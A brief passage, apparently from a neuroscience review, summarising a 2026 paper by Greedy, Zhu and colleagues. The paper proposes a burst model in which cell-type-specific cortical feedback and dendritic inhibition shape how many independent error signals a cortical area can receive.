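Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a newer burst model to explain neuron-specific dendritic errors in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*. In their theory, separate feedback pathways act on different cell types and shift the balance of excitation and inhibition in the dendrites. The theory predicts that inhibitory cells limit how many independent error signals an area can receive, so the cortex would fall somewhere between having one error signal for all neurons and a separate one for each.
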